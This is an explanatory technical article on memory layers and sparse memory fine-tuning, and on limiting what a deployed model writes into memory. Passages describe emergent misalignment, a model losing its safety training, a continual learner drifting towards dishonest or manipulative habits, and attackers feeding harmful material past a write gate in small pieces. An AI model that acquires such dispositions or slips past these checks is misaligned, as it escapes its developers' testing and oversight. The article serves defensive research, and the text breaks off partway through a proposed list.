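# Restricting and checking what AI models write into memory layers after release

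## What is a memory layer, and why limit what a deployed model writes into it?

A memory layer is a part of a language model that stores learned values in a large table and uses only a few entries for each piece of text. Each entry, or slot, has a key, which determines when the model uses the slot, and a value, which is then added to the computation. The model reads a slot when it uses the value to process text, and training writes to a slot when it changes the value. Researchers at Meta developed memory layers mainly to give a model more room for facts with little extra computation. Some of them now think a released model could also keep learning through changes to a few slots, while the rest of the model stays as the developer tested it. The safety question is how to ensure that these changes add facts without also adding new goals or habits.

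Most language models do not learn after release. Once the developer has trained and tested a model, its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay fixed. The model can use what someone types into a conversation, but it loses that information when the session ends. Continual learning is learning that continues after release and persists across sessions.

The main technical obstacle to continual learning is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a developer trains a model on new material. New learning can overwrite old learning because both are stored in the same weights. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) taught models of about 1.3 billion parameters a thousand trivia facts in sequence, then tested them on unrelated questions. Scores on the unrelated questions fell by 89% when training could change every weight.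 They fell by 71% with LoRA, a common method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, and by 11% when training changed only a few slots of a memory layer.

Forgetting affects safety as well as usefulness. Developers train models to have certain dispositions, which are tendencies that show across many situations, such as refusing harmful requests. These dispositions are stored in the same weights as the model's abilities. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out in *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* that nothing keeps the two separate, so a model that can forget old abilities can also forget its safety training.

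New training can also create dispositions that nobody intended. One example is emergent misalignment, which is broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on narrow data. Qureshi's introduction to a 2026 podcast interview with the AI safety researcher Owain Evans describes a model trained on a list of one person's harmless-looking preferences, such as a favourite soup and composer. The preferences were Adolf Hitler's, and after training the model began to identify as him, although the data would have passed a thorough safety audit. This case involved ordinary fine-tuning, not writes to a memory layer, but it shows why checking the training text may not be enough.

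### How a lookup works

A transformer, the standard design for language models, represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a vector, that is, a list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of blocks. In each block an attention layer mixes in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward layer then transforms each token's vector separately. A memory layer takes the place of the feed-forward layer in one or a few blocks. For an input vector x, a table of keys K and a table of values V, it computes:

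```
q      = query(x)
I      = positions of the k largest entries of K·q
s      = softmax(K_I · q)
y      = sum of s_i · v_i over the slots i in I
output = (y ⊙ silu(xᵀW₁))ᵀ W₂
```

The first line turns the input into a query, using a projection learned in training. Multiplying the query with each key gives one score per slot, and the layer keeps only the k slots with the highest scores. Softmax converts these scores into positive weights that add up to 1 by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. The layer then multiplies each chosen value by its weight and adds up the results.

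If a table has four slots with scores of 2, 1, 0.5 and −0.5, and k is 2, only the first two slots count. Since e² is about 7.39 and e¹ about 2.72, their weights are about 0.73 and 0.27. If the first slot holds the value (4, 0) and the second holds (0, 2), the weighted sum y is about (2.92, 0.54). The third slot contributes nothing, and this would be true even if its score were just below the second slot's.

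The last line of the formula is an input-dependent gate. The layer computes a second vector from x, using a learned matrix W₁ and the function silu(z) = z · sigmoid(z), which is close to zero for strongly negative z and close to z for large positive z. It multiplies y by this vector element by element (⊙), and a matrix W₂ converts the result back into the model's format. If the gate vector in the example is (1, 0.1), the sum shrinks to about (2.92, 0.05), and the second slot has almost no effect on this input. The same slot could have a large effect on another input. Working out what a stored value does therefore requires looking at the inputs for which the layer reads it, as well as the numbers in the slot.

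Suppose training changes the first slot's value from (4, 0) to (4, 3). For the input above, y becomes about (2.92, 2.73). The model processes text exactly as before if no token in it reads that slot. Hopes for safe continual learning rest on this locality. But every token that does read the slot gets the new value, even in text unrelated to the fact the developer meant to store.

Real tables are much larger. Lin and colleagues used a table with a million slots and four heads, which are parallel lookups with separate queries. Each head retrieved 32 slots per token. They estimate that a single token uses between 0.0002% and 0.03% of the parameters in a typical memory table.

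Comparing each query with a million keys would take too much computation for the layer to be useful. *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (Lample, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2019) avoids this by building each key from two halves, one from each of two short lists. Two lists of 1,024 half-keys give 1,024 × 1,024 = 1,048,576 full keys, which the model never has to write out. *Ultra-Sparse Memory Network* (2024), which presents a similar design, describes the result as a grid of addresses, in which the first half-key gives the row and the second gives the column.

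The layer also splits the query in two, so a slot's score is the score of its row plus the score of its column. In the example, row scores of 1.5 and 0 and column scores of 0.5 and −0.5 would produce the four totals 2, 1, 0.5 and −0.5. To find the best k slots, the layer finds the best k rows and the best k columns, adds up the k × k combinations and keeps the k highest. This gives the same top scores as searching every slot, because for any slot outside the best k rows, k slots in the same column score at least as well. The work falls from N comparisons to roughly √N + k², and Lample and colleagues estimate about a thousandfold reduction for a table of 1,024² slots when k is small.

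Each half-key in such a product-key table belongs to 1,024 slots, so training even one half-key would change when the model reads each of those slots. Lin and colleagues changed only values, which belong to one slot each.

### From storing facts to continual learning

Neural networks with a separate memory go back to the mid-2010s, but the early designs became slow as the memory grew. Lample and colleagues, most of them at Facebook, made the memory a layer that developers can train along with the rest of the model. They compared models by perplexity on a corpus of 28 billion words of news. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. A 12-layer model with one memory layer of 262,144 slots reached 15.6 and ran about twice as fast as a 24-layer model without one, which reached 16.0. They wanted to increase capacity and were not studying continual learning, but they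 noted that each input updates only a handful of slots during training, and later work built on this.

Berges, Oğuz and colleagues (2024), in *Memory Layers at Scale*, enlarged the design by two orders of magnitude, to as many as 64 million slots and 128 billion memory parameters. They let three layers share one pool of slots, added the gate, and wrote faster code for graphics processors. Replacing more than three feed-forward layers made the models worse, so the table complements the ordinary layers and cannot stand in for them. The gains were largest on questions of fact, as these scores from Berges and colleagues show (higher is better):

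| Model | Natural Questions (facts) | TriviaQA (facts) | PIQA (physical common sense) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion parameters, no memory | 7.8 | 32.6 | 72.7 |
| The same with 1 million slots | 13.7 | 42.9 | 75.4 |
| The same with 64 million slots | 20.8 | 62.1 | 77.3 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters, no memory | 25.1 | 64.0 | 78.4 |

With the largest table, the small model came close on trivia to a model that had used ten times the computation. Results like these are the main reason for thinking of a memory layer as a store of facts, but they do not show that it stores only facts. When Berges and colleagues added 64 billion memory parameters to an 8-billion-parameter model, one of two programming scores rose from 29.9 to 31.7, while the other fell from 44.2 to 42.2. Lin and colleagues also suspected that some slots help with syntax and other general features of language. A rule that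 restricts learning to the table could therefore still let the model learn things other than facts.

Berges and colleagues hoped that sparse updates would lead to less forgetting and to continual learning. Lin and colleagues, including Berges and Oğuz, pursued this with sparse memory fine-tuning, which changes only the few slots most specific to the new material. Two papers from 2026 added memory layers to existing open models, so that developers don't have to train a model from scratch. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) replaced feed-forward layers in a Qwen model of half a billion parameters, then trained it further to restore its general ability. *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* (2026) added tables of 16,384 slots at three depths of a Qwen model. Both models are small compared with commercial systems.

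Some released models now use a different kind of large lookup table. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) reports that prediction improved steadily in tests as DeepSeek's Engram module grew to 10 million slots and about 13 billion parameters. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) lists such a module among the model's components. Kellogg's *Qwen4’s 35B is really about 55B* (2026) reports that Qwen4-35B has a table of the same kind with 20.5 billion parameters. These tables have no learned keys. A fixed formula turns the last two or three tokens into row numbers, so the wording alone determines what the model reads. The tables are meant to add capacity with little extra computation, not to let the model learn after release.

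### Who is building models that keep learning

Several groups are working on models that keep learning by updating their weights, but the best-known efforts do not appear to rely on memory layers. Google Research announced one of these efforts in October 2026 in *The sleep framework*. The underlying paper, *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026), uses a chain of feed-forward blocks that each change at their own rate. The faster blocks hold recent material, and the slower ones hold lasting knowledge. In a periodic "sleep" phase, the system activates fresh parameters in a slower block and trains them to reproduce what the faster blocks have learned. In a second stage, "dreaming", the model generates practice material and trains on it without human supervision. A filter on incoming documents would miss that material, so any check on content would also have to cover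 the model's own output.

Jessy Lin, first author on the sparse memory paper, co-founded Engram, a company unrelated to DeepSeek's module of the same name. AI Engineer reports in *Enterprise AI memory and agent infrastructure* that the company launched publicly in 2026 with $98 million in funding and is working with Notion, Harvey and Microsoft. In an interview for Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, Lin said that Engram trains a separate model for each team, using many kinds of adapters (small trainable additions to a model), including LoRA, prefixes and "sparse architectures". The last term could include memory layers but is not specific to them. Lin also doubted that anyone can separate learning facts from learning skills. If she is right, that is a problem for any scheme that would admit facts but block skills.

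Trajectory, the subject of Sequoia Capital's *Continual Learning*, also wants agents to improve from records of their use. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Downes, 2026) comments on a November 2026 paper by Jiajun Fan and colleagues in which a model repairs a damaged version of itself. The hard part is finding which of 27 billion parameters to change, a much larger search than one among the slots of a single table.

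### Why limit what the model writes

The worry about all these systems is that a released model may learn from data its developer never chose. Subramani, Arike and colleagues discuss this at length in *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a 2026 sequence of forum posts. A company can drop training tasks that reward bad behaviour before release, but afterwards the model learns from whatever it meets at work. The third post, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, treats this as a further phase of training whose objective is doing the job well, and some jobs reward the wrong things. For example, people who bill by the hour can become less honest about their time, and salespeople can become more manipulative.

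This is an argument from analogy, and the post's one example from existing research is modest. In that experiment, researchers trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs of AI. According to the post, values may also change when an agent reflects on its goals and stores the conclusions, or may spread between copies of a model through a shared memory. The second route matters most for memory layers. If one table serves all users, a write from one conversation affects everyone whose text makes the model read the same slot.

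Continual learning also weakens the tests developers now rely on. So far, safety training and testing have been the last steps before release, so people use the same model that passed. If the model keeps changing, the test results apply to an earlier version. Chan made the same point about research methods in a 2026 conference talk, *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, since many of those methods assume a single, unchanging model.

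How serious this becomes depends on the kind of update. Subramani and colleagues draw two distinctions, both matters of degree. Updates are bounded if something limits how far the model can drift from the version that was tested, and unbounded if nothing does. They are legible if people can tell what the model has learned, as they can with notes in plain language, and inscrutable if they cannot. Changes to weights tend to be inscrutable, although Subramani and colleagues allow for exceptions. They consider updates that are both unbounded and inscrutable by far the most dangerous, and they generally favour memories in text.

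A memory layer is meant to provide some of the safety of bounded, legible updates while the model still learns in its weights. The updates are only partly bounded. Each one leaves the attention layers, the keys and nearly all the slots unchanged, but a limit on each update does not limit their sum. If every update may change 500 slots out of a million, 2,000 updates that never overlap would rewrite the whole table. Changing a few slots can also have a large effect, because a slot's value can be large and the model may read it when processing many different texts. To bound the drift, a developer would also need to limit the total change.

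Memory layers make it easy to see where an update changed the model. The developer can record which slots changed, when, and in response to which document, and can keep the old values. Each value is 1,024 numbers, so a backup of 500 slots takes about half a million numbers, which is tiny compared with a model of more than a billion parameters. Changes to a whole network offer no comparable list of places to look. The meaning of a change to a memory layer is still unclear, though, because the new value is a row of numbers that nobody can read as a sentence.

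The proposal to limit writes builds on this partial legibility. Under a facts-only rule, the model may learn only vetted factual content after release. The developer enforces the rule with three checks, the first of which is on the content. A write-time gate, probably a classifier, examines each piece of material before any training. It would accept a notice that an office has moved but reject an instruction to praise the company's products in every answer. An attacker could try to get harmful material past the gate in small pieces. Today's fine-tuning services can scan a whole dataset at once, as the third post of the sequence observes, but a continual learner may meet the items one at a time.

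The next check restricts training to slots that the model reads often when processing the new material but seldom when processing ordinary text. To find out which slots are in general use, the developer runs the model on a background corpus, a body of reference text, and counts how often it reads each slot. In the last check, called slot ablation, the developer tests the model with the new values in place, then zeroes the written slots or restores their earlier values and tests again. If the model flatters users or drops its refusals only while the new values are present, the behaviour depends on the write.

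Each check has a gap that the others might cover. The gate checks only the text, and the case of the dictator's favourite soup shows that harmless text can still shift behaviour. The rule for slots limits where a change is written, but not what the new value does there. Ablation tests behaviour directly, but only in the situations the developer thinks to include. Researchers have studied these checks separately, but nobody appears to have published an experiment that combines all three on a model with memory layers.

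## How does sparse memory fine-tuning choose which slots to change?

The rule for choosing slots has been tested more than the other two checks. Lin and colleagues designed it to reduce forgetting and tested it only for that, so their results don't show whether it also keeps out unwanted behaviour.

Each token reads only a few memory slots, but the many tokens in a training batch together make between a thousand and a million reads. Sparse memory fine-tuning needs a rule for choosing which of these slots to change because some of them serve general purposes. Jessy Lin's companion blog post, *The Continual Learning Problem* (2025), gives the example of a hypothetical model that reads slots 53, 6111 and 9235 after the words "Barack Obama was". Some of these may hold something about Obama, while others may help the model predict what kind of word follows "was". Training all three could teach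 the model a fact about Obama, but it could also disrupt predictions in many unrelated sentences.

### Scoring slots by how specific they are

Search engines have a similar problem with words such as "the", which appear in every document and so reveal little about any of them. A common solution is TF-IDF, short for term frequency times inverse document frequency. It gives a word a high score if the word is frequent in one document and rare in the others. Lin and colleagues apply the same formula to slots, with training batches in place of documents:

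```
score(i) = c(i) / C  ×  ln( (N + 1) / (n(i) + 1) )

c(i) = number of times the current batch reads slot i
C    = total number of reads in the current batch
N    = number of background batches
n(i) = number of background batches that read slot i at least once
```

The background corpus consists of 1,000 random batches from DCLM, a large collection of web text also used to pretrain the model. The developer counts the slot reads on these batches once, before any new learning, and stores the counts with the model.

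Suppose one slot receives 4% of the reads in a batch but also appears in 900 of the 1,000 background batches. Its score is 0.04 × ln(1001/901), or about 0.004. Another slot receives 0.5% of the reads but appears in only 2 background batches, so its score is 0.005 × ln(1001/3), or about 0.029. The second slot ranks higher even though it receives one-eighth as many reads, whereas ranking by raw counts would have put the first, general-purpose slot on top.

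Because of the logarithm, a slot's protection grows slowly as it appears in more background batches. A slot that appears in every batch scores zero, so the rule selects it only when too few other slots score higher. A slot that appears in none gets the largest multiplier, about 6.9. A slot that appears in 2 batches still gets 5.8, and it has to appear in about 30 of the 1,000 before its multiplier falls by half. The rule therefore gives very little protection to slots the model uses rarely, even if those uses are important.

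Once it has the scores, the method keeps the top t slots and trains only their values. The model still reads every slot it would normally read, so its predictions during training are the ordinary ones. The restriction applies only to the gradient, the signal that tells training how to adjust each number. Lin and colleagues implement it in one line:

```
mem = mem * mask + mem.detach() - (mem * mask).detach()
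```

The mask is 1 for a chosen slot and 0 for any other, and `detach` makes the software treat a quantity as a constant. For a chosen slot, the second and third terms cancel and leave the trainable value. For any other slot, the first and third terms are zero and leave a constant, which receives no gradient. In both cases, the expression equals the slot's current value. The method recomputes the counts, scores and chosen slots for each batch.

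The background counts in Lin and colleagues' design never change, but they do not go out of date as the model learns. The model has only one memory layer, and training leaves that layer's keys and everything before it frozen, so a given text produces the same queries and reads the same slots however many values have changed. In a model with several memory layers, the counts could go out of date, because a new value in an early layer alters the input to later ones.

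A drawback of the fixed counts is that they reflect only what the model needed for its pretraining data, not what it has learned since. If the first fact and the five-hundredth fact share slots that are rarely used for web text, the formula doesn't prevent the later fact from overwriting the earlier one.

### How much the model learns and forgets

For the main experiments, Lin and colleagues pretrained their 1.3-billion-parameter model with a memory layer in block 12 of 22. The layer's table of a million slots added about a billion parameters. They compared this model with an ordinary one pretrained on the same data and updated either by full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, or with LoRA.

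The first test was to learn single facts one after another. The researchers took 1,000 questions from the TriviaQA quiz dataset and rewrote each as a statement. Each batch contained 64 paraphrases of one statement, padded to a common length, and the method ignored any reads at the padding. Paraphrases matter because a single sentence can teach the wrong lesson. Lin points out in the post that from "Barack Obama was born in Hawaii" a model could learn only that "Hawaii" follows "in", instead of something about a person and a place. With t set to 500, each step could change 0.05% of the slots.

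Sparse memory fine-tuning learned these facts at least as well as the other methods. To measure forgetting, Lin and colleagues tested the models on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions on other subjects, and scored the answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer. The falls mentioned earlier, of 89% for full fine-tuning, 71% for LoRA and 11% for sparse memory fine-tuning, were in this score. The methods ranked in the same order on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where Lin and colleagues measured how well the model predicted the correct solutions.

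The second test used documents. Lin and colleagues chose 100 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and split the Wikipedia pages that answer them into 1,824 chunks of about a paragraph. For each chunk, a model generated varied study material, and the model being trained took one training step on it before moving to the next chunk. They raised t to 10,000 because a paragraph holds more information than a single fact. Full fine-tuning and LoRA did much better here than on single facts, probably because the material was more varied. Their best runs matched the sparse method on the 100 questions but still caused more forgetting.

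A comparison at one setting can mislead, because any method forgets less if it learns less. Lin and colleagues therefore varied the learning rate (the size of each training step) for every method. They also varied the size of the LoRA matrices and the number of trainable slots, from 25 to 1,000. Across these settings, the sparse method forgot less than the others for the same amount of learning. This is better evidence than the three percentages, which each come from a single setting.

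In the document experiment, training changed 10,000 slots at each of 1,824 steps. That adds up to about 18 million slot changes in a table of a million slots, so many slots must have changed repeatedly. Since the small limit on each step did not keep the total small, the low forgetting in that test has to come from which slots training changed and by how much.

### Which parts of the method matter

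Two further experiments suggest that the scoring rule helps explain the large gap in forgetting between the ordinary model and the memory model, even though the two also differ in design. When Lin and colleagues fine-tuned every weight of the memory model, it forgot badly and did worse on GSM8K than any of the sparse variants. When they trained all the slots that a batch read, instead of only the top 500, the model learned about as much but forgot more.

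They also dropped the background part of the formula and ranked slots by raw counts. With 500 slots, the model learned about as well as with the full formula but forgot more. With 50 slots, ranking by raw counts did worse by a larger margin on both learning and forgetting. This makes sense, because the two rankings would train the same slots if t were large enough. When t is small, a ranking that picks slots used for grammar leaves few for the fact.

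The choice of background corpus also had a strong effect. When Lin and colleagues replaced the web text with the TriviaQA material the model was about to learn, the model learned about as well but forgot more, because the counts no longer showed which slots it needed for other subjects. Natural Questions worked about as well as web text. They note that even this background might not fully protect question answering, since the formula mainly protects slots that many questions share and gives little weight to those that only a few need. They suggest that future rules could give more weight to whether a slot is used at all.

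In effect, a developer's choice of background corpus therefore determines what is protected. A corpus of web text gives little protection to abilities that hardly appear in it, or to rarely used dispositions such as refusing dangerous requests.

The optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes, also affects how much the model forgets. Most developers use AdamW, which adapts the step size for each parameter, carries some of each past change into later steps (momentum) and slowly shrinks all weights towards zero (weight decay). Lin and colleagues first used AdamW for all methods, and the sparse method already caused less forgetting than the others. Switching the sparse method to plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves each parameter by its gradient times a fixed learning rate, reduced forgetting further. The learning rates were unusually high, at 2 or 5 in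 the main results.

SGD alone does not explain the sparse method's advantage over full fine-tuning and LoRA. With SGD, the best full fine-tuning run reached an F1 of 0.65 on the new facts, compared with more than 0.7 for the sparse method. Its score on Natural Questions fell from about 0.14 to 0.01. The best LoRA run reached 0.58 on the new facts, and its Natural Questions score fell to 0.09.

Lin and colleagues say that AdamW's features can interact with sparsity in unexpected ways, but they don't explain how. One problem is that the mask only blocks gradients, and standard AdamW can change a parameter even when it has no gradient. Momentum can keep moving a slot that an earlier batch selected, and weight decay can shrink slots that no batch ever selected. Comparing the table before and after each write therefore gives developers a more reliable record of which slots changed than the mask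 does.

### How many slots hold a fact

A changed value can help with a question only if the model reads that slot when it processes the question. Training uses paraphrases of the fact, not the question itself, so Lin and colleagues checked afterwards whether the slots read for each overlap. They define a fact's core set as the slots the model reads for every paraphrase and for the question. Typical core sets contained between 100 and 500 slots, a small part of the 1,000 to 100,000 reads in a batch.

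They then looked for the smallest t at which the model could learn the answer. These are the three examples they give:

| Fact | Slots in the core set | Trainable slots needed to answer |
|---|---|---|
| The length of the swimmer Michelle Smith-de Bruin's ban | 477 | 25 |
| The name of the cat in the television series *Rising Damp* | 169 | 25 |
| The first US-born winner of golf's British Open | 193 | 100 |

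For most questions, far fewer slots were needed than the core set contains, so the slots seem partly redundant. With t at 100, the slots that TF-IDF chose tended to be read at the same places in the text as the core set, often where a name begins or ends. This is encouraging because TF-IDF had no access to the question, but the evidence is a visual comparison of a few examples, which Lin's post calls a very basic analysis. Even in these short trivia items, the relevant reads are spread over hundreds of slots, so anyone who wants to inspect or remove a fact has to deal with a group of slots.

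### A rival rule based on surprise

Four researchers at the University of Michigan proposed a different score in *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*. They wanted to choose slots whose use in the current batch is surprising given the background. Their rule uses Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and scores each slot by its contribution to the total:

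```
score(i) = p(i) × ln( p(i) / b(i) )

p(i) = c(i) / C
b(i) = (n(i) + 1) / (sum of n(j) + 1 over all slots j)
```

Here p(i) is the slot's share of reads in the batch and b(i) is its share of appearances in the background. The code adds a tiny constant to both to avoid dividing by zero. The background consisted of up to 200 batches of one example each.

Using this KL score instead of TF-IDF can reverse the order of slots. Suppose a table has 16,384 slots and the average slot appears in 20 of 200 background batches. A general-purpose slot might receive 4% of the current reads and appear in 180 background batches. Its share of the background total, which is summed over all slots, is only about 0.05%, so its KL score is about 0.17. A more specific slot that receives 0.5% of the reads and appears in 2 background batches scores about 0.03, so it ranks lower. Under TF-IDF, the specific slot ranks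 higher, with a score of about 0.021 against about 0.004 for the general-purpose slot.

This happens because each background batch counts a slot once, no matter how many times the batch reads it. Even the most popular slot ends up with a tiny background share, so heavy use in the current batch always looks unusual. A follow-up paper by the same four researchers, *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, keeps the KL formula but counts every background read. A slot with 4% of the reads in both the batch and the background then scores zero. Both papers call their rule "KL", but the two rules can behave quite differently, so their KL results should not be pooled.

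In the earlier paper, the team added memory layers to blocks 8, 12 and 16 of a Qwen model with half a billion parameters and used conversations from the OpenAssistant dataset to repair the damage. The TF-IDF rule preserved performance on Natural Questions better when the model learned from TriviaQA, while the KL rule gave more stable results when it learned from SimpleQA. The team explains both outcomes as if the KL rule kept the model close to its background behaviour, but the rule only ranks slots and contains no penalty for drifting. The paper presents its results only as graphs and gives two different sizes for the repair dataset, 10,000 and 20,000 examples. It usefully shows that a small team can add memory layers to an existing model, but it is weak evidence about which rule is better.

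### A controlled comparison on medical questions

In a more careful follow-up, the team trained a Qwen model of the same size on 60,000 questions from MedMCQA, a medical exam with four choices per question, and repeated the runs with different random seeds. They measured forgetting by perplexity on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and by accuracy on TriviaQA. Each of the three memory layers had 16,384 slots, and a training step could change 512 of them.

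They tried two ways of fitting a memory layer into the finished model. In the replacement version, the memory layer takes the place of a feed-forward layer, as before. In the additive version, the feed-forward layer stays, and the model multiplies the memory layer's output by a scale that starts at 0.01, then adds the result to the feed-forward layer's output. In some runs, they trained this scale along with the slots.

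| Method | MedMCQA accuracy (%) | WikiText perplexity (lower is better) | TriviaQA accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.4 | 13.15 | 25.6 |
| Replacement memory, KL | 35.4 | 16.58 | 17.9 |
| Replacement memory, TF-IDF | 35.5 | 16.50 | 20.7 |
| Additive memory, KL | 36.9 | 12.72 | 25.2 |
| Additive memory, TF-IDF | 34.6 | 12.77 | 25.5 |
| Additive memory, trainable scale, KL | 37.8 | 13.14 | 22.3 |
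| Additive memory, trainable scale, TF-IDF | 36.9 | 13.46 | 24.5 |
| LoRA | 39.0 | 15.47 | 19.3 |
| Full fine-tuning | 39.8 | 18.91 | 16.3 |

The team emphasises the results for additive memory with the KL rule. It gained 2.5 points on the medical questions, slightly improved perplexity, and lost 0.4 points on TriviaQA, which is within the variation between seeds. LoRA gained 4.6 points on the medical questions but lost 6.3 on TriviaQA and raised perplexity by about 18%. Full fine-tuning gained 5.4 points on the medical questions but lost 9.3 on TriviaQA and raised perplexity by about 44%.

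Low forgetting came with less learning here, unlike in Lin and colleagues' experiments. Additive memory with TF-IDF, the original rule, forgot almost nothing but gained only 0.2 points. With a trainable scale, it gained 2.5 points. The KL rule with a trainable scale learned the most of the sparse variants but lost 3.3 points on TriviaQA. The team suspects that the KL rule keeps selecting the slots that a batch reads most heavily, some of which may hold facts from pretraining.

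The table shows LoRA and full fine-tuning at only one setting each, so a gentler LoRA run might also have gained 2.5 points with little forgetting. Lin and colleagues' wider search over settings is better evidence on this question, although it covers a different model and task.

The replacement version failed. It gained about one point, raised perplexity by about 26% and lost 5 to 8 points on TriviaQA. These results reflect the replacement of layers in a finished model more than the choice of slots. Qwen had learned to rely on the layers that the team removed, and 50,000 OpenAssistant responses were apparently not enough to restore what was lost. Lin and colleagues' model avoided this problem because it had its memory layer throughout pretraining. A developer who wants to use the method on an existing model should probably add memory next to the original layers, which in this case made the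 model about 10% larger.

The team acknowledges that it did not separate the effects of sparse updates from those of the preparatory training on OpenAssistant. That training changed every part of the memory layers before slot selection began, and it may explain why perplexity ended up below the original model's. The run was also long for a table of this size. Three passes over 60,000 questions in batches of 16 took 11,250 steps, so each memory layer received up to 5.8 million slot changes, or about 350 per slot.

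### Evidence from larger models

Nobody appears to have repeated these experiments on a much larger model with learned keys. The nearest evidence comes from tables without learned keys, like those in DeepSeek's and Qwen's recent models, where the wording of the text alone determines which rows the model reads. Wu (2026), in *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, used Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has 125 billion parameters and another 51 billion in such a table. The model learned to inflect words in seven languages, one after another, including Northern Sami, Navajo and Amharic. Wu trained either the table rows the model read for each language, a single LoRA adapter for all languages, or a new LoRA adapter for each language that was then merged into the model.

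Wu measured drift, which is how much the model's internal vectors for a fixed set of mathematics and programming texts changed, as a percentage of the vectors' original size.

| What training changed | Drift on mathematics (%) | Drift on code (%) | Mathematics problems solved, of 128 | Final accuracy on the seven languages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 0 | 0 | 71 | not reported |
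| Table rows only | 26 | 15 | 68 | 56.9 |
| One shared LoRA adapter | 97 | 39 | 32 | 65.8 |
| A merged LoRA adapter per task | 64 | 35 | 94 | 69.0 |

Changing only the table disturbed the rest of the model least. With this method, drift on mathematics reached about 25% after the first language and then stayed level, while drift kept growing overall with both forms of LoRA. The mathematics scores need some caution because many of the gains and losses came from answers in a format the grading program could not read.

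The table also learned less, and its tasks interfered with one another. For Navajo, the model gave correct forms for 6 of 64 test words just after training, against 23 of 64 with either form of LoRA. Training on later languages harmed earlier ones as much as it did with shared LoRA, by Wu's measure of how well the model still predicted the correct answers. Fixed background counts leave Lin and colleagues' method open to the same interference, since they protect what the original model knew but not what it learned in later updates. However, Wu's experiment does not directly test their method, because it trained every row that a task read, with no ranking against a background. It also used a single random seed.

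*Delta N-gram* (Wu, 2026), a follow-up, shows what can go wrong without such a ranking. Wu trained a small network to write to the same table without computing a gradient for each write. After 35,000 writes, eight rows caused most of the disturbance to mathematics text near the point where the table feeds into the model. These rows belonged to the message formatting that every training example shared, and the changes to them had grown to between 4 and 12 times the size of the original rows. Setting those changes to zero removed over 98% of the disturbance at that point.

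Comparing the counts with those from background text could have excluded these rows, but only if the background contained the same formatting, which ordinary web pages mostly lack. A chat model that learns from conversations would need conversations in its background corpus, such as the OpenAssistant data that the Michigan team used.

Developers can also discourage changes to common entries without forbidding them. *EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) edits facts in a table of this kind by working out what change the model needs and dividing it among the entries the model reads. The size of each entry's change is penalised, more heavily if the entry's phrase is short or common. Suppose a rare entry and a common one should together produce a change of 1, with penalties of 0.1 and 0.9 respectively. Minimising the squared error plus the penalties changes the rare entry by about 0.83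 and the common one by about 0.09.

On CounterFact, a test of edited facts, the method succeeded on 97% of unseen paraphrases, compared with 59% for ordinary training of the entries read at the subject's name. Both scored 85.2 on keeping unrelated facts intact, close to the unedited model's 86.8. Ordinary training of the entries read at all tokens lowered that score to 66.6. Much of the protection in this test therefore seems to come from changing only entries read at the subject's name, which fits the pattern Lin and colleagues saw in their core sets.

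### What the tests leave open

The experiments on learned-key memory layers used models with 0.5 and 1.3 billion parameters. Lin's post predicts that the method could work better in larger models, because small models have to store many unrelated things in the same parameters and larger ones could keep them further apart. This is plausible but so far untested.

The tests of forgetting are also narrow, covering only factual questions, school mathematics, sentence completion and predicting ordinary text. The Michigan team notes that instruction following, programming and multi-step reasoning may degrade differently. A model could also keep its average score on such tests while losing something that few of the questions require, and TF-IDF is least able to prevent this kind of loss.

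Lin and colleagues also used unusually tidy training material. Each batch covered one fact or one paragraph in many wordings, which makes the relevant slots stand out in the counts. A model learning after release would be trained on documents that mix subjects, contradict one another or repeat boilerplate. The rule would still choose the top t slots from each batch, but nobody has shown how well those slots would match the facts the developer wanted to add.

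## Can the choice of slots keep changes of behaviour out?

To reduce forgetting, sparse memory fine-tuning avoids most of the slots that a model reads when processing ordinary text. This probably also reduces accidental damage to good behaviour, which may depend on those slots. It offers much less protection against text that teaches a new disposition, because the method ranks slots only by how often the model reads them.

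The argument for the rule is that a disposition, unlike a fact, shows in many situations, so a change that creates one has to affect many kinds of text. TF-IDF steers training towards slots that few kinds of text use. A write about an office move should have little effect on conversations about cooking, because the model would seldom read the changed slots there. Emergent misalignment should also be less likely, since it occurs when narrow training changes answers to unrelated questions.

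Experiments on Engram tables, which have no learned keys, show that a write can have very local effects. Li (2026), in *User as Engram*, stored personal facts in models of up to 1.22 billion parameters. A LoRA adapter trained on one user's facts more than tripled the largest model's average loss on unrelated text, while writing the same facts into table rows left that loss unchanged to four decimal places. For 16 facts that Li traced through the model, nothing changed at any position outside the phrase that triggers the fact. Consistent with this, Cai and colleagues found that in over 92% of their model's new errors on unrelated questions, the model had read a changed entry.

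Memory layers with learned keys are probably less local, because they match a query with keys instead of looking up exact words. With Lin and colleagues' settings, each token reads 128 slots, so a conversation of 100 tokens involves 12,800 reads. If those reads were spread evenly over a million slots, about six would fall on the 500 slots that a single write can change. The ranking lowers this number by choosing slots that the model seldom reads, but nobody appears to have measured by how much.

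### Marking slots that must never change

A developer could go further and protect the slots that matter for safety. Nobody appears to have tested this, so the following steps are a proposal:

1. Collect conversations in which the released model behaves well. They should include refusals of harmful requests, honest answers to people who want flattery, and helpful answers to harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. All should use the same message formatting as real conversations.
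2. Run the model on these conversations and record how often it reads each slot, and with what weight.
3. Mark the slots with high totals as protected, and store the list with the model.
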